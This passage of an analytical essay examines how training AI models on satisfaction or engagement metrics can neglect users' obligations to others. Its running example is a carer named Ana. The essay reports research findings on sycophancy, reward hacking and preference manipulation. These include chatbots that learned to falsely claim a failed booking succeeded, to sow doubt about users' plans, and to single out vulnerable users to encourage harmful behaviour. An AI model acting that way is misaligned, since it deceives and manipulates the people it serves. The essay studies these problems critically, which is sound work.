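| Autonomy | Users decide matters within their own life and purview, though Claude may voice concerns | Users can change the defaults, and OpenAI tries to keep hard rules few |
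| Well-being | Claude gives weight to the user's long-term flourishing, without paternalism | OpenAI commits to optimizing replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them |

Anthropic lists final goals and well-being separately, which comes close to Sen's distinction, and leaves Claude to judge how much each should count. OpenAI relies more on what the user asks for, although the February 2025 version of the Spec already allowed the assistant to push back politely when a request conflicted with the user's best interests.

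The constitution's "unstated standards" could also cover Ana's honesty. Its example is a programmer who doesn't want Claude to switch programming languages but might not think to say so. Claude could infer Ana's rule in the same way if it knew that she had once rejected "soon" as an answer for her father. More reliably, she could give either company's assistant a standing instruction never to suggest telling him something untrue.

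### When training rewards a breach

Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to create training data and rank responses. Ranking can bring back the problem with penalties. Unless a breach disqualifies a response, a sufficiently soothing lie can still rank above an honest answer.

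OpenAI admits that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and says it treats this as a serious bug. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. The preference-model test shows that the pressure towards a written ideal can be weak. However, the Claude models it used came out before Anthropic published the constitution, so the test can't show how well training on that document works.

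Disqualifying replies works only as well as the system that checks them. Suppose the assistant drafts 32 notes for Ana, 16 of which contain a lie, and the checker independently misses 5 per cent of lies:

chance that at least one lie gets through = 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56 per cent

If the lies are the most comforting notes, the assistant will choose a lie more than half the time, even though the checker catches 19 lies out of 20.

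OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios to measure how well its models follow the Spec. A good result would mean that the models keep OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI could not learn from it whether Ana had kept her own.

### Overriding Ana for her own good

Suppose the assistant has Ana's instruction and predicts that she would sleep better if she gave up her rule. It could tell her so. It could also hold back the honest drafts and show her only the soothing ones, but that would be paternalistic. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's standard definition of paternalism is interfering with someone's freedom or autonomy, without her consent, because doing so will make her better off. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him.

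The charge is especially serious when a person has chosen on principle. A doctor who hides cigarettes from a patient at least serves the patient's wish to live longer. Ana knows that being honest makes her lose sleep, and she has decided to accept that. An assistant that overrode her to protect her sleep would replace her aim with a different one.

Defenders of intervention can reply that people make mistakes. Mill himself thought it right to seize a man who was about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Ana may wrongly believe that honest answers confuse her father less than lies do. Going along with a user's convictions can hurt the user too. Sharma and colleagues found people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most of them still held those beliefs.

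But these are factual mistakes, which an assistant can usually correct by telling the user the facts. If Ana has heard the evidence and still won't lie, the remaining disagreement is moral. Many carers think comforting lies are kind to people with dementia, and they may be right, but how well Ana sleeps isn't evidence for or against their view.

If the truth made Ana's father grieve again every evening, urging her to lie for his sake would not be paternalistic toward her. Her principle would then conflict with what she owes him.

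Anthropic and OpenAI both mostly side with the user. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's choices about matters within their own purview, even if those choices may harm them, and considers unrequested moralizing a fault. OpenAI says that if its models followed only the instructions it considered good for society, the company would be judging morality at a very broad level.

Ana's choices are harder to respect when they conflict. A month ago she told the assistant never to suggest a lie. Now, at three in the morning, after her father's fourth call, she types that she just needs something to tell him so he'll sleep. If the assistant suggests a lie, she may regret it by breakfast, but if it refuses, it may be holding her to a rule she now thinks is cruel. It could remind her of the earlier instruction and ask which one to follow, though that would keep her awake a little longer.

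## Obligations to other people

Ana would refuse to lie to a stranger as much as to her father, but she doesn't owe a stranger a visit to his bedside at three in the morning. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) point out in *Deontological ethics* that people owe duties like this visit only to those they have a particular relationship with, a relationship they may not have chosen, like Ana's with her father.

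### Demanding, releasing and forgiving

Philosophers call a duty "directed" when one person owes it to another. A promise is the simplest example. Suppose Ana promises her neighbour Marek that she will drive him to the hospital on Friday. He can remind her and insist that she come, or he can release her by telling her that he has found another lift. If she forgets, she should apologize to him, and only he can forgive her. Other neighbours may think badly of her, but they can't release her from the promise. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* argues that this special standing to receive an apology and to forgive is the practical difference that direction makes.

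According to *The Significance of a Duty's Direction*, the person owed a duty also decides, within limits, how much it matters. A bad cold may be reason enough for Ana to break her promise and stay at home if Marek tells her he would be almost as happy on the bus, but probably not if he tells her he waited five months for the appointment.

Ana's father is a harder case because he can no longer use these powers reliably. On a bad night he tells her to go away, and she would be wrong to treat this as releasing her from looking after him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute what makes a duty owed to one person rather than another. Supporters of the will theory, such as H. L. A. Hart, would say Ana owes the lift to Marek because he controls whether she has to give it. That theory struggles with her father, who can't reliably exercise that control. Supporters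 of the interest theory, such as Raz, think a duty is owed to the person whose interests it protects. This fits her father better, but it has trouble explaining why Ana would still owe the lift to Marek if he had asked her to drive his sister instead.

The philosopher Laura Valentini thinks talk of duties "owed to another" conflates several things, including the powers to demand, waive and enforce a duty, and that we should name the one we mean. This is good advice for anyone designing a metric, because each one calls for different evidence. A company would have to ask Marek whether he released Ana from her duty, but someone would have to examine her father to learn whether he got the care he needs.

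The metrics in the earlier sections rely almost entirely on data from the user, who in these cases is the person who owes the obligation. Suppose Marek's daughter tells Ana on Friday that he doesn't need the lift. In one version, he had asked her to pass this on. In the other, she misunderstood him, and he waits outside for an hour and misses his appointment. If he never mentions it, Ana's clicks, ratings and questionnaire answers are the same in both versions, so by the invariance test they can't show whether she did what she owed him. If the company asked her whether she had kept her promises that week, she would sincerely say yes in both versions.

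### Advice that takes the user's side

When someone asks an assistant about a quarrel, the assistant usually gets only that person's account. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how often AI models take the user's side and how this affects what users intend to do next.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions in about 87 per cent of replies with a clear position, compared with 39 per cent for human advisers. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as deception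 or self-harm, the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of replies with a clear position.

Stanford University (2026) gives the example of someone who deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship", though the girlfriend might have described the deception differently.

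The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication, and these were the majority. When those replies are included, using figures from the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in 577 of about 3,000 replies to requests for advice, or 19 per cent, against 12 per cent for human advisers. Most of the other models also exceeded the human rate, but two did not. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently. In December, according to the Associated Press (2026), Anthropic called its latest models the least sycophantic so far.

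To see how such replies affect people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (the preprint reported two, with 1,604). In two of the three, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the Reddit forum. In one quarrel, a man tells his parents and siblings at a family Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took the man's side or told him he was wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written the reply, but this did not clearly change how much the reply influenced their view of the quarrel.

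In the remaining experiment, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how much they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings to measure willingness to make amends.

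| After an agreeable reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, human or AI label | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeable model more. In both the first imagined-quarrel experiment and the live chat, they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. A company that trained on ratings or return visits would therefore favour replies that make users less willing to apologize. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update it later withdrew partly because of favourable feedback of this kind.

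In the conversations, the agreeable model brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, and mentioned the other person less often than the critical model did, which may partly explain the effect. Its instructions told it only to treat the user's actions as reasonable and didn't tell it to leave anyone out. When the conversation is about whether the user behaved well, that instruction may be enough to make the model leave out the other person.

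These experiments measured intentions, and nobody checked whether participants made up with anyone. The closest evidence of behaviour is a letter participants wrote to the other person in the imagined quarrel. Half apologized or admitted fault after an agreeable reply, compared with three-quarters after a critical one. But the quarrel wasn't theirs and nobody received the letter, so apologizing had no consequences for them.

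The experiments also had no neutral model, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people less willing to apologize, and how much from criticism making them more willing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI, and two members of its team had also worked on the earlier experiments. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. This is some reason to doubt that agreement alone caused the whole difference, although blaming someone isn't the same as being unwilling to apologize.

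Using an agreeable AI for several weeks may make people less satisfied with their social interactions. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to use an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI, for three weeks. Those with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, although both groups spent about as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the agreeable AI.

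Someone who is less willing to apologize doesn't always owe an apology. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues deliberately looked for ambiguous quarrels, and the critical model treated every user as being in the wrong. Some participants may have ended up ready to apologize for things they had every right to do. To judge that, the researchers would have needed to talk to the other people in the quarrels, but their questionnaires, like the companies' metrics, covered only the user.

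### Raising everyone's well-being

A company could respond by training its assistant to raise everyone's well-being, not only the user's. Ana's father's score would then count too. This would be an improvement, since the assistant would no longer recommend earplugs if he suffered more from them than Ana gained. It would also give some weight to the other person in a quarrel.

The company has scores only for people who supply them. It has none for Ana's father, who doesn't use the assistant and can't fill in a questionnaire, for the people who will drink the groundwater in sixty years, or for the frogs in the field. It could use estimates instead, such as a nurse's rating of Ana's father's comfort or a hydrologist's forecast. But it would have to decide which people and animals to include and how much each should count, and a survey of its present users couldn't settle that fairly.

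Suppose the company solved these problems and had a perfect well-being score for every person and animal. On Tuesday evening Ana sits with her father, while a volunteer sits with Mrs Lindqvist, who lives three streets away and also has dementia. In another version they swap, because Ana finds Mrs Lindqvist better company. Neither patient recognizes the visitor, and suppose that everyone is exactly as well off in both versions. If w₁ is one individual's well-being, w₂ the next one's, and so on, the company's score is

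score = F(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

Every w is the same in both versions, so the score is the same under any formula F, including one that gives extra weight to the worst off. But Ana spends the evening with the person she owes care to in only one version. The score therefore fails the invariance test for her obligation, even though it includes everyone's well-being.

A utilitarian could reply that if Ana's father is just as well off with the volunteer, he has lost nothing. On this view, family duties are a useful division of labour, because children usually know their parents' needs better than strangers do. Ana should therefore normally look after him herself, but she has no such reason to when somebody else would do it equally well. Many deontologists disagree. McNaughton and Rawling report their view that a person should sometimes keep a promise even if she could do more good by breaking it.

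Some obligations allow substitutes. If Ana has flu, finding a good carer for the night may be what she owes her father. But she would still have to arrange it, and a score based only on how everyone feels would be the same if the carer had come without Ana arranging it.

The company could try giving her father extra weight in the version of the score that Ana's assistant uses:

score for Ana's assistant = Ana's well-being + 3 × her father's + everyone else's

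This comes closer, because the assistant would now treat his comfort as more of a concern for her than a stranger's comfort. But someone has to choose the 3, and the formula still gives the same result for the two Tuesdays. The weight given to Marek would also have to rise on Monday, when Ana promises him the lift, and fall again if he releases her from the promise on Thursday.

### Counting the wishes of people who care

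A company could also argue that it is right to ignore what Ana wants for other people. An argument by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) seems to support this. He distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets for herself, from external preferences, about what other people get. Dworkin thought that utilitarians, who claim to count everyone equally, fail to do so when they count external preferences.

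In one of Dworkin's examples, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who don't swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer is supported by both his own preference and an admirer's, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. In another example, racists who aren't ill want scarce medicine to go to a white patient although a black patient needs it more. Adding up everyone's preferences would let their contempt help decide who gets treated.

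The argument also applies to people who care about each other. Suppose the county can pay for one night carer, and Ana's father and Mr Okafor, who has no family, need and want the help equally:

personal preferences only: Ana's father 1, Mr Okafor 1

with Ana's preference for her father: Ana's father 2, Mr Okafor 1

Mr Okafor loses because he has no daughter. Hart objected in 1979 that this isn't double counting, and here he could point out that Ana and her father are two people with one preference each. That count seems right, but it doesn't make the result any fairer to Mr Okafor.

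Dworkin's argument is weaker when the people affected can't express preferences. The county can't count the preferences of people who will drink the groundwater in sixty years, because they don't exist yet. Including Ana's preference that they have clean water would count them only once, and excluding it would leave them out entirely.

His argument was about how a government should weigh citizens' claims against each other, which Ana's assistant doesn't have to do. If it helps her write to the county about a night carer, the county still decides who gets one, and can ignore how much she loves her father. If the assistant refused to help because her wish was about someone else, she would have to write the letter herself, and the county's decision would be no fairer.

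A company that combines many people's ratings to train one system is closer to Dworkin's county. Some Twitter users who approved of posts attacking the other political side may have wanted their opponents humiliated. Dworkin's argument gives the company a reason not to let such wishes shape everyone's feed, but no reason to stop Ana's assistant from helping her keep a promise to Marek.

### A fiduciary with one client

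Some writers propose giving assistants a duty to serve one person well, like that of a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, who must act in another person's interests. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that assistants designed to seem like trusted advisers should have an adviser's duties, including disclosing conflicts of interest, protecting private information and putting the user's interests before engagement.

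Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies fiduciary duties to the companies that develop assistants. These companies control how an assistant behaves, while users come to rely on it over months and can't check whether it is working in their interests. Lange argues that a company that designs an assistant to seem attentive and supportive invites this reliance, and has in effect undertaken to act for the user. The company then owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Training an assistant to raise engagement or satisfaction can conflict with loyalty, and the company can breach its duties even if no user comes to harm.

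These are directed duties. The company owes them to Ana, and a measure of how she feels can't show whether it has met them. But Lange deals only with what the company owes its user, and leaves conflicts between users for later work. If Ana and Marek each had a loyal assistant, this proposal would not require either company to find out whether Ana still owed Marek a lift.

Fiduciary loyalty makes the omission worse if Ana's "best interests" include only her well-being. A company that ignores her father because it has no data on him could start asking about him. But a company with a duty to put Ana's well-being first might have to recommend the earplugs even after learning that he needed her at three in the morning.

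Loyalty doesn't have to mean this. Erickson treats it mainly as a ban on self-dealing, in which an adviser profits at the client's expense. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes part of loyalty as giving all the benefits of an agent's actions to the principal, the person the agent acts for. That would stop Ana's assistant from steering her to a pharmacy that pays the company a commission, but it wouldn't stop Ana from using the assistant to help her father, just as a lawyer's loyalty to a client doesn't rule out drafting a will that leaves everything to charity.

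On this reading, a loyal assistant can help Ana with any obligation she tells it about, but it may do less well with those she has forgotten or would rather not think about. Erickson wants a fiduciary assistant to challenge users gently and to be free to refuse illegal or highly unethical requests. He suggests considering, among other things, whether a harm falls on other people when deciding what the assistant should prevent. But leaving Marek without a lift is neither illegal nor highly unethical, so a rule about refusals wouldn't help him.

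A company could instruct its assistant to ask about the other person whenever a user describes a quarrel. *AI Agents and the Law* warns that secret instructions from a company can violate loyalty if they conflict with the user's. The company could largely avoid this problem by telling users about the instruction and letting them turn it off.

Ana may also be a fiduciary herself. Suppose a court has put her in charge of her father's money, which she must spend for his benefit. She asks her assistant whether to replace his night carer with a cheaper, less experienced one, so that there is more left for her to inherit. An assistant that considered only Ana's financial interests would recommend the cheaper carer. A good lawyer would tell her that her inheritance can't be a reason to switch, because the money is for her father's care. The assistant could tell her the same if she had mentioned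 whose money it was.

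## What optimization does to a goal the metric leaves out

An assistant that has no information about what Ana owes her father does him no harm if she only asks it about tax forms. The omission matters more once it advises her on how to spend her evenings, because any extra hour she spends on something the metric counts has to come from something else.

Suppose Ana has 10 free hours a week, which she divides between rest (r hours) and her commitments to her father and the campaign (c hours). By her own standards, the week is worth √r + √c. The square roots mean that the first hour of either is worth more to her than the tenth. The company can't observe this value, so it trains the assistant to raise a score of her feelings:

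target = √r + k√c

Here k is how strongly her commitments show in her feelings. It is negative if they only wear her out, and judging by the surveys of happiness and choice, it is probably higher for her father than for the landfill. If the assistant finds the split with the highest score and Ana follows its advice, then for any k of zero or more

c = 10k² / (1 + k²)

| k | Hours for commitments | Hours of rest | Value of the week to Ana | Value lost |
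|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 5% |
| 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 9.9 | 3.46 | 23% |
| 0 or below | 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 29% |

At k = 0.5, Ana spends 60 per cent fewer hours on her commitments but loses only 5 per cent of the value of her week. The extra rest makes up for most of her loss, but it does not compensate her father. Because she loses so little, her answer would hardly change even if the company asked her how the week had gone by her own standards.

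### Why omitted goals fall to their minimum

The bottom row of the table is an example of a general result. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point she can have more of one only by accepting less of another. She gives a machine a metric that rises with some of these attributes and omits the rest, and the machine raises the metric as far as it can.

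They prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the metric, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

The minimum may be tolerable. In the example, Ana can't spend fewer than zero hours on her commitments, so her week is never worth less than 3.16. The theorem requires two further conditions for the loss to have no limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Her father's health, for example, could fall much further than her hours.

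Their own example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, and the metric includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and community well-being at 7 each. If no attribute can fall below zero and the system shifts resources gradually and evenly, it passes through these stages:

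| | Revenue, engagement quality | Diversity, community well-being | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1, 7.1 | 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A company that checked the true value midway would conclude, correctly, that the metric had worked so far.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the machine keep every attribute the metric omits at its current level. Any gain in the metric is then a real gain, but the designers have to protect many attributes they may not be able to list.

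The other is to let the person change the metric while the machine is running. Suppose Ana starts with 2 hours of rest and 8 for her commitments. An extra hour of rest is then worth about twice as much to her as an extra hour for her commitments, so a target of more rest helps her. By the time she has 5 hours for each, she should change the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee improvement, provided the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. A wasteful machine might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the metric, so the safest choice would be to switch it off at once.

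Combining the two remedies gives the best possible outcome in their model, but only if both sets of assumptions hold. Ana would also have to notice what was getting worse, and she can't correct for her father's toothache if he can't describe it.

### Teachers, builders and bonuses

Economists had studied a similar problem in people's pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports these critics under certain conditions. In its simplest form, with perfectly accurate tests, the best bonus for each unit of basic skills is

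bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value of a unit of basic skills, B₂ is the value of a unit of higher-level thinking, and d is how many units of higher-level thinking a teacher gives up to teach one more unit of basic skills. If B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 1.5, the best bonus is 0.25 when d is 0.5 and −0.2 when d is 0.8. A negative bonus means the school should discourage teachers from raising test scores, even though basic skills are valuable. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, d is negative. At d = −0.5, the best bonus is 1.75, which is more than basic skills are worth alone.

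By the same reasoning, how hard a company should optimize Ana's mood score depends on what the extra rest displaces, and the score doesn't measure that.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. The bonus would draw the builder's attention away from courtesy and detail, which are harder to measure. If that unmeasured work is essential and competes for the same attention, a fixed fee is best. They cite evidence that, as the theory predicts, electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when some of the work was hard to measure.

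The fixed fee works in their model because a builder will do some work without a bonus and is willing to divide that work as the homeowner prefers. A feed with no target has no such willingness. An assistant that follows Ana's instructions may be more like the builder.

### When the harm does not follow

Ana's rest and her commitments don't always compete. If she is so tired that she snaps at her father, an hour of sleep may improve his evening more than an hour of her company. The assistant may also save her time by dealing with the pharmacy. But at k = 0.5 it would leave only a fifth of her free time for her commitments, so she would need 25 free hours to spend 5 on them.

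Weak optimization can also be harmless or even helpful. Take Ana's exhausted week again, with k = 0.5:

2 hours of rest: target 2.83, value to Ana 4.24

5 hours of rest: target 3.35, value to Ana 4.47

8 hours of rest: target 3.54, value to Ana 4.24

The target rises with every hour the assistant moves to rest, but the first three hours help her and the next three undo the benefit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in training: a high reward goes with real quality early on but later reflects superficial features. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable theoretical agent that maximizes a metric does worse than one acting without any information about what people want, unless the metric contains an astronomical amount of that information. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some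 metric lets it do better than the agent without that information.

Strong optimization can also magnify a tiny flaw, as it did with the assistant that almost always suggested the lie. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, and shows that training amplifies both. If an assistant is equally likely to give a comforting lie or an honest reply before training, and the spurious part scores the lie 0.02 higher, the assistant will lie 50.5 per cent of the time after training with a strong penalty for changing its behavior (β = 1), but 88 per cent of the time with a weak one (β = 0.01).

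Optimizing a metric further can stop helping the goal without harming it. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimization goes from useful to useless and then to harmful as very large errors in the metric become more common relative to real differences in the goal.

Ana could also set a hard constraint, such as at least 4 hours a week for her commitments. If k is 0.5 or below, the assistant would then recommend exactly 4 hours, and her week would be worth 4.45, almost the best possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise found that employers can use restrictions instead of bonuses when performance is hard to measure. But Ana has to choose the minimum in advance. In a week when her father is ill and needs 7 hours, the assistant will still recommend 4 unless she changes the minimum.

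Ana can also ignore some or all of the advice. If she starts with 5 hours for each and moves only a quarter of the way towards the split recommended at k = 0.5, she still spends 4.25 hours on her commitments and loses less than half a per cent of the week's value. That protection may be weak, since most people in the British advice trial said they had followed the chatbot's advice. It is weaker still with a feed, which can use up the hour before Ana has decided how to spend it.

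### Changing what the user wants

All of this assumes that Ana's goals stay the same. A system can also raise its score by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first one he sees scores −100, but it changes him, so each later one scores +100. Each score correctly records what Bob wants at the time. After three, the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the total will convert him.

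The same could happen to Ana's campaign. Suppose she rates each week from −10 to 10 and gives −5 to a week of campaigning without results. The assistant could spend four weeks persuading her that the campaign is hopeless. She would rate those weeks −10, then stop caring about the landfill and rate every later week 5.

| Total after | She keeps campaigning | The assistant talks her out of it |
|---|---|---|
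| 4 weeks | −20 | −40 |
| 6 weeks | −30 | −30 |
| 52 weeks | −260 | 200 |

A company that measured satisfaction over two weeks would have no reason to train an assistant to do this, but one that measured it over a year would. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the person's average score afterward can exceed the best average available without it. This is a problem for proposals to replace quick approval with long-term satisfaction. Measuring over short periods isn't safe either, because it rewards clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later.

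The company could judge the assistant by what Ana wanted at the start. That would remove the reward for talking her out of the campaign, but the assistant might keep her campaigning even after she had found good evidence that the site was safe. Judging the assistant by what she wants at the end would reward it for making her easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious one requires every version of the person to like the result at least as much as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The Ana who campaigns and the Ana who has given up disagree, so the assistant might have to stay out of the matter. The paper's examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would with real users.

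The mathematics also can't determine which changes are acceptable. Ana might give up because the assistant showed her a sound groundwater study or because it wore her down, and her ratings could be the same either way. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, in a single step and in total. Such limits would slow the manipulation, but they could also block the study's effect.

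### Simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared recommenders on simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards the same tastes, and one that considered only the next choice did so less. Penalizing a recommender when users' tastes moved away from how they would have developed with random recommendations reduced the unwanted shifts while still producing engagement. The researchers pointed out that ordinary engagement metrics don't count such shifts, so a system could overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well.

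Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the chatbot had to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted this. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to make users doubt their plans, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?", since users who decide to stay at home no longer mind having no ticket.

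In another task, only 2 per cent of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to identify those users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers had written signs of gullibility into the vulnerable users' descriptions, however, and real users may be harder to identify.

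### When people adopt the metric as their own

People can also change their goals to match a metric without any system steering them. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes friends of a relative who skipped the opera on a European holiday because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. In value capture, as he defines it, someone with rich or still-developing values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, and it comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own life.

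Suppose Ana starts a page for the campaign, and the app shows her how many people liked each post. She may still say she wants to stop the landfill, but judge each week by its likes and post more videos of neighbours shouting. Nguyen calls this "application capture", because the metric replaces the way she applies her value while she still describes the value in the same words. If she checks every month whether the likes are bringing people to hearings, and changes her approach when they aren't, she is using the metric as a tool and this isn't capture.

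A metric looks better than it is when it has captured users' goals. Once Ana cares mainly about likes, a count of likes measures what she wants quite accurately. A company that tested its metric against users' current goals would find that the two matched better than before, even though Ana was no closer to stopping the landfill.

Nguyen's main evidence comes from people and institutions. Sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that after a magazine began ranking American law schools, most applicants came to care about the rankings directly, whereas earlier applicants had often thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities, to protect their rank. The applicants are a clearer case of capture than the schools, which faced real penalties for falling in the rankings and so may have changed their behaviour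 without changing their values.

People often agree to this because a simple target motivates them, and Nguyen doesn't think it is always wrong. He objects that a standardized value can't fit each person's circumstances, and that people flourish when they adjust their values in response to interest, boredom and other feelings. That argument works well for Ana's choice of a hobby but less well for her obligation to her father. Getting up at three in the morning will probably never feel rewarding, and that doesn't show that she should care about it less.

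### Evidence from real users

Experiments show that conversations with chatbots can change what people value. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short discussions made people's moral judgements either stricter or more lenient, and the effects had grown two weeks later. The researchers were testing deliberate persuasion, so the result doesn't show that training a chatbot on a metric leads it to change people's values.

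*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people's preferences changed without any attempt to persuade them. About 980 people used an AI daily for a month. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the share who said they would choose an AI for such conversations rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. Among those assigned to other topics, the share choosing an AI barely changed. If Ana came to prefer talking to the assistant, her brother might hear less about their father. But these are stated preferences, so she might still call him.

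In deployed products, the best-documented effects are on what systems show and write. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait in recommender systems and flattery by chatbots as consistent with their theory, and the GPT-4o update is a later example. These cases don't show that a deployed system has made its users care less about their causes or spend less time on the people they owe care to. To test that, a company could randomly assign users to assistants tuned more or less strongly to the same metric, then track their goals and how they spend their time for a year. It would also need to ask people close to the users, such as Ana's brother, who might notice a change in her before she did.

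## Progress on the user's own goals as the target

If a company tracked Ana's goals for a year to see how its metric had affected them, it could use that record in place of the metric. It could ask her what she wants to achieve, check later how much progress she has made, and train its assistant to help her make more. Her goals could include the landfill and her father's care as well as her own sleep. This measure is closer than the other metrics to what Sen called agency achievement, because it tracks how far the things she values have come about rather than how she feels about them.

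### Finding out what Ana wants

People are bad at listing their own goals, so asking Ana for hers may not be enough. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2008 study in which people often left out objectives that they later recognized as important. A model could instead infer Ana's goals from her messages and documents, but these record what she has done, which may not show what she wants to happen. If she spends three nights asking about care homes, a model may infer that she wants to move her father into one, when her brother wants that and she is preparing to argue against it.

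Molinaro and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and write mainly about office work, suggest combining the two methods. The system proposes goals, the person accepts, changes or rejects them, and the system records which goals the person stated and which it guessed. The researchers warn that this record would make it much easier for others to monitor a person's work. Ana's record would contain her father's medical problems and her plans against a waste company, so she would have good reason to ask who can read it.

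A goal like "keep the landfill out" is also hard to check a month later. For *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that keeps asking questions until a goal has a date and a measurable outcome. It then helps the user make an if-then plan, which ties an action to a particular moment. Ana's goal might become to file an objection by 14 March with test results from five wells. Her plan might be that when the volunteer arrives on Tuesday to sit with her father, she will phone the next neighbour on her list.

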